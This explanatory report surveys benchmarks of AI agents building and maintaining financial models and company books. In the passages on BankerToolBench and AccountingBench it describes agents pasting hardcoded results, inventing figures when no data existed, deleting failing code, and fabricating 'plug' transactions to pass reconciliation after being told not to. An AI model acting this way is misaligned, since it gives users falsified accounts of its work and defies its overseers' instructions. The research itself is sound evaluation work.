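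Even the top score on the public leaderboard in October, 54.5%, doesn't show whether agents have become better at finding faults. An agent could reach that score while still repairing only 12 of the 100 faulty workbooks if it completed about 74% of the other tasks.

Greater initiative could even make an agent worse at repairs. Kimi warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it runs into minor problems or an ambiguous request, and advises developers to set explicit limits. A request to audit a workbook is inherently ambiguous, and an agent that "corrects" a deliberate choice by the previous owner introduces an error.

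## Why do financial models built from scratch come out wrong?

An agent that builds a financial model from scratch has no earlier formulas to copy, as it would if it were adding a year to an existing workbook. It has to decide how many sheets to make, whether a column covers a day or a year, whether costs are negative numbers, and which calculations use the results of others. Every formula it writes afterwards depends on those decisions. In October 2026, the most accurate agent in *MBABench-2.0* got all the figures right in only 45% of the hardest tasks.

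### Three statements and a valuation

Many financial models link three statements:

- The income statement lists revenue and costs over a period and ends with the profit.
- The cash flow statement lists the cash that came in and went out over the same period.
- The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on a given date. The difference, called equity, belongs to the owners.

In the example workbook, the firm makes a profit of 180 in 2027. Suppose it pays no tax, and customers still owe it 40 of that year's revenue on 31 December. Cash then rises by only 140. On the balance sheet, assets rise by 180 (140 in cash and 40 owed by customers), matching the 180 that the profit adds to the owners' equity. If the agent forgot to subtract the unpaid 40 when calculating cash, cash would rise by 180 and assets by 220, and the balance sheet would be out by 40.

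Careful builders add a row that checks for such gaps, but it only shows whether the statements agree with each other. If the agent had used the wrong growth rate, all three statements would be wrong and the balance sheet would still balance.

A discounted cash flow valuation turns the forecast into a price. Money that arrives later is worth less today, because a buyer could invest today's money and earn a return on it. At a discount rate of 10%, 110 in a year's time is worth 100 now. For a three-year forecast,

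value = C<sub>1</sub>/(1 + r) + C<sub>2</sub>/(1 + r)<sup>2</sup> + (C<sub>3</sub> + T)/(1 + r)<sup>3</sup>

Here r is the discount rate, and each C is the cash that the business produces in one year for its lenders and owners together. T is the terminal value, an estimate of what the business will be worth when the forecast ends. If cash then grows forever at a rate g, T is C<sub>3</sub>(1 + g)/(r − g).

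Suppose the firm produces 170, 180 and 190 in the three years, and 2% more each year afterwards. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth 2,266 at the end of 2026, and about 80% of that comes from the terminal value. Subtracting the loan of 500 leaves 1,766 for the owners. At 9%, the firm would be worth 2,592, leaving 2,092 for the owners, 18% more than at 10%. An agent that picked the wrong rate would get no error message, and its valuation would still look reasonable.

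### From competition tasks to 101 new ones

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from two financial modelling competitions and a training course. In "Bread and Butter", a 2015 competition task, a fund is thinking of buying a fictional company called Macrohard. The agent gets a PDF of assumptions, such as 6.5% interest for the next ten years, and has to build the three financial statements and work out the yearly return on the purchase. An AI model then scores the workbook out of 100 for accuracy, formulas and formatting.

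The benchmark came out in May 2026. In the version updated that August, the best score, which includes partial credit, was 92.4 on easy tasks but 72.6 on medium-hard ones. An easy task needs no deep knowledge of finance, while a recent graduate would need an experienced modeller's help to do a medium-hard one. It is unclear what makes the harder tasks harder. The difficulty grade combines task size (one third), calculation complexity (one third), finance knowledge (one sixth) and Excel skill (one sixth), so length alone can't explain the lower scores.

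For *MBABench-2.0*, largely the same researchers had finance experts write 101 new tasks, including 30 medium-hard and 20 hard ones. Each task is a workbook with instructions, assumptions (sometimes several hundred), a list of questions with blank answer cells, and sometimes supporting data. The experts also estimated how long each task would take a modeller with about three years' experience, by adding up a range of times for each step. The longest task came to 33 hours.

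A workbook fails if any answer is wrong, missing or hardcoded, even when the hardcoded value is correct. The marking is lenient about form, so 0.05 counts as 5% and a cost may have either sign, but an answer in thousands instead of millions is always wrong.

The workbook must also meet most of a list of 129 criteria, of which between 105 and 126 apply to any one task. The agents don't see this list, but they get a short guide, like one a firm might give new staff, that sets conventions for colours, signs, units and layout.

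| Importance | Criteria | Violations allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 12 | 1 | No assumptions typed inside formulas |
| Highly important | 41 | 2 | Rows that check the key totals |
| Important | 52 | 3 | Numbers aligned to the right |
| Not absolutely crucial | 24 | 2 | A dash in place of zero |

The best of more than 20 agents, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Many agents with weaker models or harnesses passed none. Each agent tried each task once, so the 16% has a standard error of nearly four percentage points.

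Wrong figures explain only part of this low rate. Merged cells, inconsistent fonts and leftover yellow highlighting all count as highly important faults, so a workbook with all three fails even if every number is right. The most accurate agent got all the figures right in 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and the top agents solved most of the easy ones. No agent passed more than 16%, so the most accurate one must have failed at least two tasks in five despite getting the figures right. It scored 45% on the hard tasks, but that is nine out of 20, so chance could have changed the figure considerably.

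Poeltl and colleagues did not measure how often people would pass, so it is hard to say how much of the failure reflects weak agents and how much a demanding standard. They argue, reasonably, that a human pass rate would depend on who the people were, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. Even the reference solutions might not pass. The experts wrote them to supply correct answers, sometimes without the documentation and formatting required of the agents, and nobody marked them against the other criteria.

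### Ten years of linked days

One medium-hard task, DayMonthYear, would take an experienced modeller about nine hours. The agent has to forecast a company's three statements for each of the 3,653 days in ten years and total the daily figures by month and year. It then values the company from its monthly cash flows and answers 130 questions. Poeltl and colleagues point out that none of the rules is difficult alone, but the agent has to apply all of them across thousands of days that depend on one another.

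Some costs, for example, are defined as a daily average, but the company incurs them only from Monday to Friday. If the average is $100 a day, each weekday has to carry 7/5 of that, or $140, so that the week still totals $700. An agent that enters $100 for each weekday records only $500. The missing $200 a week then spreads through the workbook:

1. After the first week, profit and cash are both $200 too high.
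2. Each day's opening cash is the closing cash of the day before, so the extra $200 stays in every later balance, and each new week adds another $200.
3. After ten years, or about 522 weeks, cash is roughly $104,000 too high.
4. The valuation counts about $10,400 of extra cash per year. If the discount rate is 8% and the cost would have continued for ever, the company looks about $130,000 too valuable, before tax.

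The balance sheet balances on all 3,653 days because profit and cash are wrong by the same amount. An error that affected only one of them would show up in the balance sheet. For example, if a $100 expense reduced profit but was never deducted from cash, the balance sheet would be out by $100 from that day on.

An agent might also save work by dividing a yearly cost of $36,500 into twelve equal months of $3,041.67. At $100 a day, the correct figures are $3,100 for January and $2,800 for February. The yearly total is still right, so checking it would not reveal the error, but the valuation uses monthly cash flows.

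The valuation date is another source of error. In this task, Excel's NPV function discounts cash flows to 31 December 2026, but the agent has to value the company as of 20 July 2027, 201 days later. At a discount rate of 8%, a company worth $80 million in December would be worth 80 × 1.08<sup>201/365</sup>, or about $83.5 million, in July, ignoring any cash it paid out in between.

Finally, the discount rate depends on the valuation it is used to calculate. The task uses the weighted average cost of capital, which averages the returns that lenders and owners expect, weighted by how much of the company each group finances. The owners' weight depends on the value of their equity, which the valuation is supposed to find. The agent therefore has to guess the equity value, calculate the rate, value the company, and repeat with the new equity value until the numbers stop changing.

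Poeltl and colleagues give the example of an agent that guesses $60 million, arrives at $80 million and reports it without recalculating the rate. The size of the error depends on the company. Suppose lenders have provided $40 million at 6%, the owners expect 12%, and the company produces $11.52 million a year forever and pays no tax. In the first round, the rate is (60 × 12% + 40 × 6%)/100, or 9.6%. The company is worth $11.52 million/0.096, or $120 million, which leaves $80 million after subtracting the debt.

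| Round | Equity assumed ($ million) | Cost of capital | Equity calculated ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 9.60% | 80.0 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 10.00% | 75.2 |
| 3 | 75.2 | 9.92% | 76.2 |
| 4 | 76.2 | 9.93% | 76.0 |

The answer settles at $76 million, so the agent that stopped after one round would be about 5% too high.

Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's app for office work, was the only agent to answer all 130 questions correctly. When asked how the money shareholders had paid in affected cash flow (26.4 million), seven agents gave the balance of that money (933.6 million). An agent can make that mistake even if its financial model is sound. GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT for Excel built the daily balance sheet incorrectly, so its cash was off by about 47 million, and it also got the circular calculation wrong. Kimi K3 approximated the daily forecast with 120 months instead of building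 it.

Claude Fable 5.1 also failed the task. It hardcoded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially. These faults violate two ultra important criteria, and the rule allows only one such violation.

### Correct figures that nobody can update

Companies reuse their forecasts. If a purchase is delayed by six months, a user of a well-built workbook can move the start date by changing one cell. On DayMonthYear, 11 of the 14 agents that ran in commercial tools built a fixed timeline, which users would have to extend or shift by hand. Fixed timelines were rare in easy tasks and common in tasks of medium difficulty or harder.

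In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 built a loan schedule with exactly 1,008 columns and told users on the cover sheet to copy the last column if they needed more. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol built a schedule with 5,200 periods for a loan that needed 180, and the formulas for each year had to search all 5,200. A flexible timeline needs some spare periods, but too many make the workbook slow.

Agents also tended to put more logic into each formula as tasks got harder. On one hard task, Claude Fable 5.1 got the right answers using nested formulas across roughly 150,000 cells. A reviewer would struggle to confirm those answers, or to find the error if they were wrong.

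Hardcoded results make a workbook even less useful. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, Yen and colleagues found that Claude had calculated the correct results elsewhere and pasted them in. ChatGPT Pro and the agents in both companies' Excel add-ins often did the same.

Live formulas can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In another workbook from that study, Claude had to add up a company's results for the last four quarters, but the range it used was off by one quarter. The quarters were so similar that the final answer still matched the expected one, though it might not with next year's data.

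By October, most agents wrote their main calculations as live formulas, though the weaker ones still typed values into their summaries. The summary sheet in one Gemini 3.8 Flash workbook had 61 typed values and no formulas.

### Five causes of wrong figures

Poeltl and colleagues looked at every attempt with a wrong final answer and assigned each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Share | Example |
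|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line sat unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Faulty building | 11% | Modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100%, so that the market looked about 50 times too large |

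The causes differ between stronger and weaker agents. Among the 12 stronger agents, which were based on Claude and GPT, misreading and poor judgement accounted for 85% of wrong attempts, and building and delivery failures for 13%. Among the eight weaker agents, which were based on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer mistakes in building and delivering the workbook, but they misread instructions and misjudged conventions no less often.

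Better coding alone would therefore help the leading agents only a little. The most accurate one failed 55% of the hard tasks. If 13% of those failures came from building and delivery, eliminating that 13% would raise its accuracy from 45% to about 52%.

Misunderstanding was a much smaller problem in *Finch*, where it was the first error in only 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures. The two studies define their categories differently, but a difference like this makes sense because the existing formulas in an inherited workbook show how the firm pays salaries or counts loan payments. An agent building a model from scratch has only the instructions and its knowledge of finance.

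The instructions may have partly caused some of the misreadings. Poeltl and colleagues repeatedly revised the wording to remove ambiguities, and every question has a single correct answer. But when seven agents make the same mistake on the same question, the wording may still be unclear.

The 2% for missing sense checks counts only attempts in which the missing check was the main cause, but a check could also have caught errors in the other categories. For example, paying everyone twice is classed as a misreading, and an agent would have noticed it by comparing the yearly payroll with the number of employees and their salaries. Many agents add checks, but these often test only whether the workbook is consistent with itself.

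### What bankers expect without saying so

Investment banks depend heavily on conventions that junior bankers learn on the job. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 100 banking tasks. It drew on 502 current and former bankers, who answered surveys, gave interviews or helped build the tasks. The tasks took bankers five hours on average and up to 21. The agent gets files, market data and company filings, and has to deliver what a senior banker would expect. This includes a workbook in 86 of the tasks, and often slides or a document as well. Each task is graded against its own list of criteria, 150 on average.

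GPT-5.4 did best of the nine models tested in April 2026:

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Bankers would send it unchanged | 0% |
| It meets every critical criterion | 2% |
| It is acceptable in all three runs | 13% |
| It is acceptable in a single run | 16% |

"Acceptable" means a weighted score of at least 80%. Lau and colleagues chose that threshold because it best predicted which deliverables bankers would say needed no more than light edits. The top pass rate in *MBABench-2.0* is also 16%, but this is a coincidence because the two tests have different rules.

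GPT-5.4 was at least consistent, succeeding on mostly the same tasks in each run. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that more than half of the bankers would still use the output as a starting point.

One task was to model the software company Datadog buying another, PagerDuty. The workbook had to show whether the deal would raise or lower Datadog's earnings per share if it paid in cash, in shares or half in each. GPT-5.4 did the whole calculation in Python and wrote only the results into the workbook, although its script included a function for inserting formulas. Changing the purchase price in the workbook would therefore not have updated the results. The workbook scored 22 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 produced workbooks that looked promising, but they had also typed in most of the key values instead of calculating them with formulas.

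In another merger, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from costs. This error is hard to notice because it doesn't change profit. Suppose two merging companies together have revenue of 1,000 and costs of 800, and expect to save 75. Profit is 275 whether costs fall to 725 or revenue rises to 1,075. But adding the savings to revenue gives a profit margin of 25.6% instead of 27.5%, and anything the workbook forecasts as a share of revenue would be too high.

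Lau and colleagues sorted the failures in GPT-5.4's runs into four groups:

- Faulty code or formulas made up 41%. In one run, a script crashed, and the agent deleted the offending line instead of fixing it.
- Faulty reasoning made up 27%, including the misplaced savings.
- Giving up on a search made up 18%. One agent repeated the same failing request for a company filing four times, ignored the advice in the error message, and finished a bond analysis with one of the five documents it had tried to download.
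- Invented figures made up 13%. While comparing several drugs, the agent confirmed that no filings were available for one manufacturer, then filled in specific trial results anyway.

Code and formulas caused a much larger share of failures here than building and delivery did among the Claude and GPT agents in *MBABench-2.0*. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but Lau and colleagues classified the steps that failed during a run, while Poeltl and colleagues looked only for the causes of errors in the final figures.

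On average, the nine AI models scored lowest on capitalization tables, which set out a company's debt and equity (34.4 out of 100 over three tasks), and merger models (35.2 over six tasks). They averaged 57.5 on the five tasks that involved finding potential buyers or targets. With so few tasks of each type, the order could easily change if more were added.

Lau and colleagues tested whether agents fail because they lack knowledge that an experienced banker would have. They added this knowledge, such as definitions and conventions, to each request, and then also added the expected layout. Both additions raised scores significantly, which supports the idea that agents fail partly because they haven't been told the conventions. The layout instructions may also have raised scores by making the request more similar to the grading list.

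Newer agents do far better on shorter banking tasks. According to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*, Gemini 3.7 Flash completes 71.3% of the investment banking tasks in the APEX-Agents benchmark. But Lau and colleagues estimate that those tasks take a human 1.36 hours on average, and only 17% of them require the agent to produce a file. Most of them therefore don't test whether an agent can design a workbook.

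## What happens when the work continues for many rounds or many months?

In 2025 Penrose, an accounting software company, had AI agents close a real firm's books month after month. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those human accountants had calculated. Later in the year they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025).

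An agent might produce results like these because it gets worse at the work over time. But the books could also become less accurate even if the agent works equally well every month, because each month starts from the previous month's balances. If it adds an error of 1% in the same direction every month, the books will be about 12% off after a year.

### How a long session changes what the agent works from

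After a hundred tool calls, the director's request is a small part of the text in the context window, and most of the rest is old printouts of cells. Details can be lost when the harness summarizes this text to make room. Suppose the agent found on its third call that the bank's new 7% rate applies to every loan except one in euros. If the summary includes the rate but omits the exception, the agent will probably apply 7% to the euro loan too.

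The record can also go out of date when the file changes. Suppose the agent inserts a row in the Debt sheet to show each year's interest rate, which moves the interest for 2030 from F3 to F4. Many calls later, it relies on an old printout and writes the profit formula as `=Forecast!F3-Debt!F3`. The formula subtracts the rate, 0.07, instead of the interest, 35, so profit before tax comes out as 243.03 instead of 208.1.

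In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end accounting tasks. Mercor explains in *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* that a model might spot a discrepancy early, then leave it out of its final journal entry or contradict it.

Benchek and colleagues also ran three of the models with and without a limit of five million tokens per task, and all three scored slightly higher with the limit. The researchers suggest that agents without one keep exploring past their best answer and accumulate text that dilutes the final version. But the harness also told the agents at every step how many tokens they had left, which may have made them commit to an answer sooner.

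In the same test, models scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, probably because hard tasks take more tokens and also produce more failures. Long runs themselves don't seem to be the cause, since scores rose when Benchek and colleagues gave the models larger budgets.

### Adding one number per turn

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models get worse as a task goes on, even when the steps stay equally easy. Each model was given a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Every turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, so the model could fail only in carrying out the steps.

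Suppose "apple" is 42, "table" is −17 and "grape" is 8. The correct totals are 42, 25 and 33. A model that answers 42, 26 and 34 has made one mistake, in the second turn. Its last total is wrong only because of that mistake, since it added 8 correctly. Sinha and colleagues count the last turn as correct, which keeps inherited errors out of the turn-by-turn score, but the task as a whole still counts as a failure.

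All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also dropped as the runs went on, which would not happen if the chance of error on each turn were fixed.

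The models might have been struggling with the growing length of the text or with the mistakes it contained. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with invented ones, controlling how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone hurt them. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the more mistakes even the large models made.

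The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. At turn 100, the thinking versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on correct results may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. It may also have helped that the earlier reasoning was no longer in the record and that the models didn't refer back to their old answers.

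Most agents now run on thinking models, so self-conditioning may be a much smaller problem for them. However, the evidence comes from one family of models on one artificial task, and an agent extending a workbook does have to refer back to its earlier formulas so that the new ones fit. For models without thinking, keeping only the most recent turns also helped. That works for a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but an agent halfway through a forecast can't safely discard its work on the first half.

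Sinha and colleagues also looked at records of agents failing at more realistic tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These records can't show that the early mistakes caused the later ones, since an agent may also repeat itself because the task is too hard for it.

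A single spreadsheet job may end long before turn 100. Most of the *Finch* workflows in the tool-call study took fewer than 20 calls. But a workbook goes through many jobs, and each new session starts with the file as the previous one left it.

### Twenty edits to the same file

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage builds up as models edit documents repeatedly. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields. The edits come in pairs, and the second edit undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits the ledger of the non-profit Hack Club into one file per expense category. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers can score the result against it without writing a reference solution.

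They then apply another pair of edits to the returned file, and continue until it has gone through 20 edits. The model has no record of earlier sessions. If it leaves a $40 payment out of all the category files, the merged ledger won't contain the payment either, and the model can't tell in later sessions that the payment ever existed.

The table shows how much of the content survived, averaged over all fields, for the three best of the 19 models. The last column shows what would have survived if every pair had done the same proportional damage as the first.

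| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at the first pair's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |

The damage slowed as the edits continued. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first pair of edits and 0.6 in the tenth, probably partly because most documents had fewer than ten different pairs, so later rounds repeated earlier ones. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 preserved 87.1% of the content when it repeated a single pair ten times, but 66.9% when the pairs varied. The damage never stopped, and after 100 edits GPT-5.4 had preserved only 58.7%.

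These smooth averages come from sudden failures in individual files. Laban and colleagues looked for pairs of edits that lowered a file's score by at least ten points. GPT-5.4 had at least one such drop in 55% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 50% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38%, and these drops accounted for more than 80% of each model's losses. An owner who checks a file after four edits could easily find it intact and then lose a large part of it in the next two.

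The damage done by the stronger models was also harder to see. The weakest models mostly deleted content, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, deletion explained only about a quarter of the loss. The rest was content that was still there but wrong. An accountant can detect missing entries by counting them, but has to compare the amounts to find one that has changed.

Larger files fared worse. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on five kinds of document, including ledgers and spreadsheets in text form, at several sizes. After two edits, it had preserved 97.3% of documents with about 1,000 tokens and 90.1% of those with 10,000. After 20 edits, the figures were 91.4% and 59.9%. The median *Finch* workflow has about 150,000 tokens, roughly 15 times as many as the larger of these documents.

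These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to workbooks, because in the main experiment the model had to write out the edited document in full each time and could introduce an error in any line. A spreadsheet agent that changes fifteen cells with a script normally leaves the others alone. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic harness with file tools and code, though, all four did slightly or considerably worse, with GPT-5.4 falling from 71.5% to 68.3%. But GPT-5.4 used code for only 45% of its edits, and the benchmark deliberately excludes jobs that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Results also varied by field. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost perfectly, while earnings statements were among the documents that models handled worse.

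Every edit began in a new session, so a long history of mistakes in the context window can't explain the losses. The damage passed between sessions through the file, and it could make later edits harder. Among the edits with the worst results, 8% had become impossible, typically because an earlier session had destroyed the content they referred to.

### A year of month-end closes

A company's books carry over from month to month in much the same way. To close a month, accountants record every transaction in the ledger and assign it to an account, such as sales or rent. They also reconcile each bank account, which means explaining any difference between the ledger and the bank's statement. The closing balances then become the next month's opening balances.

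Suppose the bank statement for 31 January shows $50,000. The company sent a supplier $2,000 that day, but the bank won't process the payment until February, so the ledger should show $48,000. If an agent has recorded a customer's payment of $3,000 twice, the ledger shows $51,000 instead. The agent could do one of three things:

- It could find the duplicate and delete it, which makes everything right.
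- It could leave the duplicate, and February would open with $3,000 too much cash.
- It could invent an expense of $3,000. The ledger would then show $48,000 and pass the check, but sales and costs would both be $3,000 too high.

Penrose's benchmark, AccountingBench, used a year of data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Members of the benchmark team described the set-up in a Hacker News discussion, reproduced on the website frontpage. The agents received a ledger with eight months of earlier transactions to use as precedents, and could query the data and write their own Python tools. The team cleared the context every month, so the agents started each month from the ledger the previous month had left, though they could still look up past decisions and comments.

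Claude and Grok 4 stayed within the range of human accountants for the first few months. The team said the agents started well because the opening balances were correct and they could treat new transactions the way the company had treated similar ones. The agents still made some mistakes, such as recording a web hosting bill as a software subscription when the company counted hosting as a direct cost of its product.

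Later, a bank account's opening balance might differ from its statement by more than $100,000. The agents then tended to do nothing, or to make a first pass through the transactions without removing duplicates, so the next month's opening balances were even harder to make sense of.

When the accounts wouldn't reconcile, agents sometimes invented transactions or used unrelated ones to make up the gap. One agent's log contains the line "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". The team had explicitly told the agents not to do this, which helped at first, but the agents eventually ignored the instruction. A commenter in the discussion noted that human bookkeepers do this often enough to have a name for it, a "plug".

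Errors of 1% a month in random directions would partly cancel, and the balances would typically be about 3.5% off after a year (1% × √12). A drift of more than 15% suggests that the errors mostly went in the same direction or that they grew over time. The team's account of the later months supports the second explanation.

Claude also showed signs of decline within a single month. After a tool failed two or three times, Claude tended to avoid it for the rest of the session. In a couple of early runs, Claude fixed the bug in a tool and then never tried the tool again.

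AccountingBench covers one company and models from 2025. Its chart shows the best of three runs for each model, so a typical run may have been worse. Penrose also has a commercial interest in the results, since poor results for general-purpose models make specialised accounting software look more necessary.

### Newer models, one month at a time

The accounting tests of 2026 mostly set separate tasks. *APEX-Accounting*, from July, freezes each of ten fictional companies at one month-end, so an agent's mistakes never carry over into the next month. Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the grading criteria, the most of any model. Each model tried every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 fully passed 21.5% of the tasks at least once, the highest share. The most consistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed all eight attempts on only 2.6% of tasks.

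Agents therefore often fail at month-end work even when they aren't building on their own earlier errors. These tasks are probably harder than an ordinary month, because the experts who wrote them planted contradictions in the files. A ledger can be within 1% of the right balances and still contain several wrong entries, each of which might fail a criterion, so the scores don't show that newer models do worse than those Penrose tested.

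Some reported scores are higher, but they also come from separate tasks. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists a top score of 71.5%, on a set of 100 tasks instead of 160. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, reports 84.2% for Grok 4.5, the best of 42 models, in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026). Its test included 12 questions on month-end closing, but an agent could answer all of them correctly and still be unable to keep one set of books accurate for a year.

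Continued work can even make agents better. In *FinEvo-Bench*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 120 finance tasks in shuffled order. The tasks covered 20 kinds of work, such as analysing a borrower's accounts, with six cases of each. After every task, a model judge told the agent where it had lost marks, and the agent wrote down lessons. The harness then deleted the conversation but kept the lessons. In a second condition, the agent did the same tasks in the same order, but the harness deleted the lessons too.

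All four harnesses in the test, running the model Qwen3.7-Max, scored 9 to 19 points higher out of 100 with the lessons. The benefit was 6 to 9 points larger on the last three cases of each kind than on the first three, so the agents gained from practice.

These conditions were much easier than a year of bookkeeping. A mistake about one borrower didn't alter the next borrower's files. The agents also received detailed feedback after every task, based on the same grading list the judge would use for later cases of that kind, so part of what they learned may have been the judge's criteria. A bookkeeping agent whose invented expense passes the reconciliation check gets no such correction, and might save the method as a precedent.

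### Which experiments can tell the causes apart?

To distinguish inherited errors from a decline in the agent, researchers need to vary the file and the session separately:

| | New session | Long session |
|---|---|---|
| Correct file | The agent's ordinary error rate | Adds any decline in the agent |
| File containing earlier errors | Adds the effect of inherited errors | Adds both |

Sinha and colleagues come closest to isolating a decline in the model's performance, because they judge each turn against the previous total and control what the model sees of its earlier turns. Laban and colleagues isolate damage carried from round to round in the file. Neither study used real workbooks.

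AccountingBench did use real books, and clearing the context each month rules out one long, overfull session as the cause of the drift. But the later months had more data as well as different opening balances. Penrose could test whether inherited errors caused the drift by giving an agent the human accountants' balances at the start of the tenth month. If the agent came within 1% again, inherited errors would explain most of the drift. If it didn't, the later months were probably harder in themselves, or the agent was following bad precedents from its own earlier decisions.

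## What reduces the errors, and what catches the rest?

A company can get better workbooks from the same language model by running it in a different harness, letting it reason for longer, or having it check each part of the work before starting the next. The remaining errors tend to look right, so a person has to spend time finding them, which can use up much of the time the agent saved.

### The same model in different software

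Yen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both in the vendors' software and in a plain harness they had built themselves. Both models scored far higher in the vendors' software. The vendors don't publish how their harnesses work, so the researchers couldn't tell which features made the difference.

Not every vendor's harness is good, though. The Excel add-ins produced messier workbooks than Claude's web app, with inconsistent font colours and missing units. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, human operators gave 30 tasks to four spreadsheet products, including Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel. None of the products did better than the models in the benchmark's plain harness, and the best of them scored 15.4%.

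*SpreadsheetBench 2* also tested the model GLM-5 on 50 tasks in four harnesses. GLM-5 completed 15.45% of them in the benchmark's own harness, 14.20% in Claude Code, and 8.66% in each of two other coding tools, Cline and Kilo Code. Its cell-level scores differed by at most about four points. The largest gap in completion rates amounts to three or four tasks out of 50, so chance could explain it.

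In MBABench-2.0's larger comparison, changing the harness affected a workbook's overall quality much more than the accuracy of its figures. The Excel add-ins, for example, often left out names for key inputs, sources for assumptions and notes explaining the formulas, all of which help a reviewer. The smaller effect on accuracy fits the paper's finding that most wrong figures came from misread instructions and poor judgement. A harness can give the model better tools for writing cells, but the model still has to work out what the instructions mean.

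More reasoning reduces errors a little. Poeltl and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons. It scored 86.9 out of 100 at low effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at the maximum. The maximum setting therefore recovered about a quarter of the marks lost at low effort. But these scores include partial credit, so they don't show how many more workbooks would pass.

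### A map of the workbook

Many of the failures in inherited workbooks began when an agent edited cells without knowing what they were connected to. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SheetCompass*, tried to prevent this by giving the agent a map:

1. A script finds every table in the workbook and links each column to its table and to the columns beside it.
2. The system compares headings and sample data, partly by asking a language model, and links columns that seem to belong together, such as product codes on two sheets.
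3. One agent splits the request into steps and picks out the relevant part of the map.
4. Another agent writes the code, which may refer only to tables and columns on the map.
5. A third agent turns the request into a checklist, compares the result with it, and sends the work back if something is wrong.

He and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-5 on three older test sets. SheetAgent is a rival system that doesn't use such a map.

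| System | SheetCopilotBench | SpreadsheetBench | SheetRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SheetCompass | 71.3% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| Without the map | 56.4% | 14.5% | 41.4% |
| Without the checking agent | 61.5% | 16.2% | 45.1% |
| SheetAgent | 70.0% | 15.1% | 44.8% |

Removing the map lowered the score by between 7 and 15 points. That probably overstates the map's value, because He and colleagues designed the other parts to rely on it. SheetAgent scored 70.0% on the first test set without a map. On the other two sets, the full system beat SheetAgent by about 7 points, which is a fairer estimate of the combined benefit of the map and the checks.

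The map also doesn't record which cells a formula uses, and those links matter most in a financial model. It connects columns that look related. In the firm's workbook, it might link the interest on the Debt sheet to the profit on the Summary sheet, but it wouldn't show that the interest depends on Assumptions!B2. An agent can get the formula links exactly by tracing the formulas with a script.

### Checking one stage before starting the next

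In the ten-year workbook, a growth rate from the wrong row of a market report made 49 formulas return wrong values. If the agent had checked the rate against the report before writing formulas that used it, it would have had only one cell to correct.

*Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning* describes a system in which one agent extracts the structure of a sheet and another compares the extraction with the original before any later step uses it. The second agent checks only uncertain or complicated regions, which it can turn into an image or a formatted table. The rationale is that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one.

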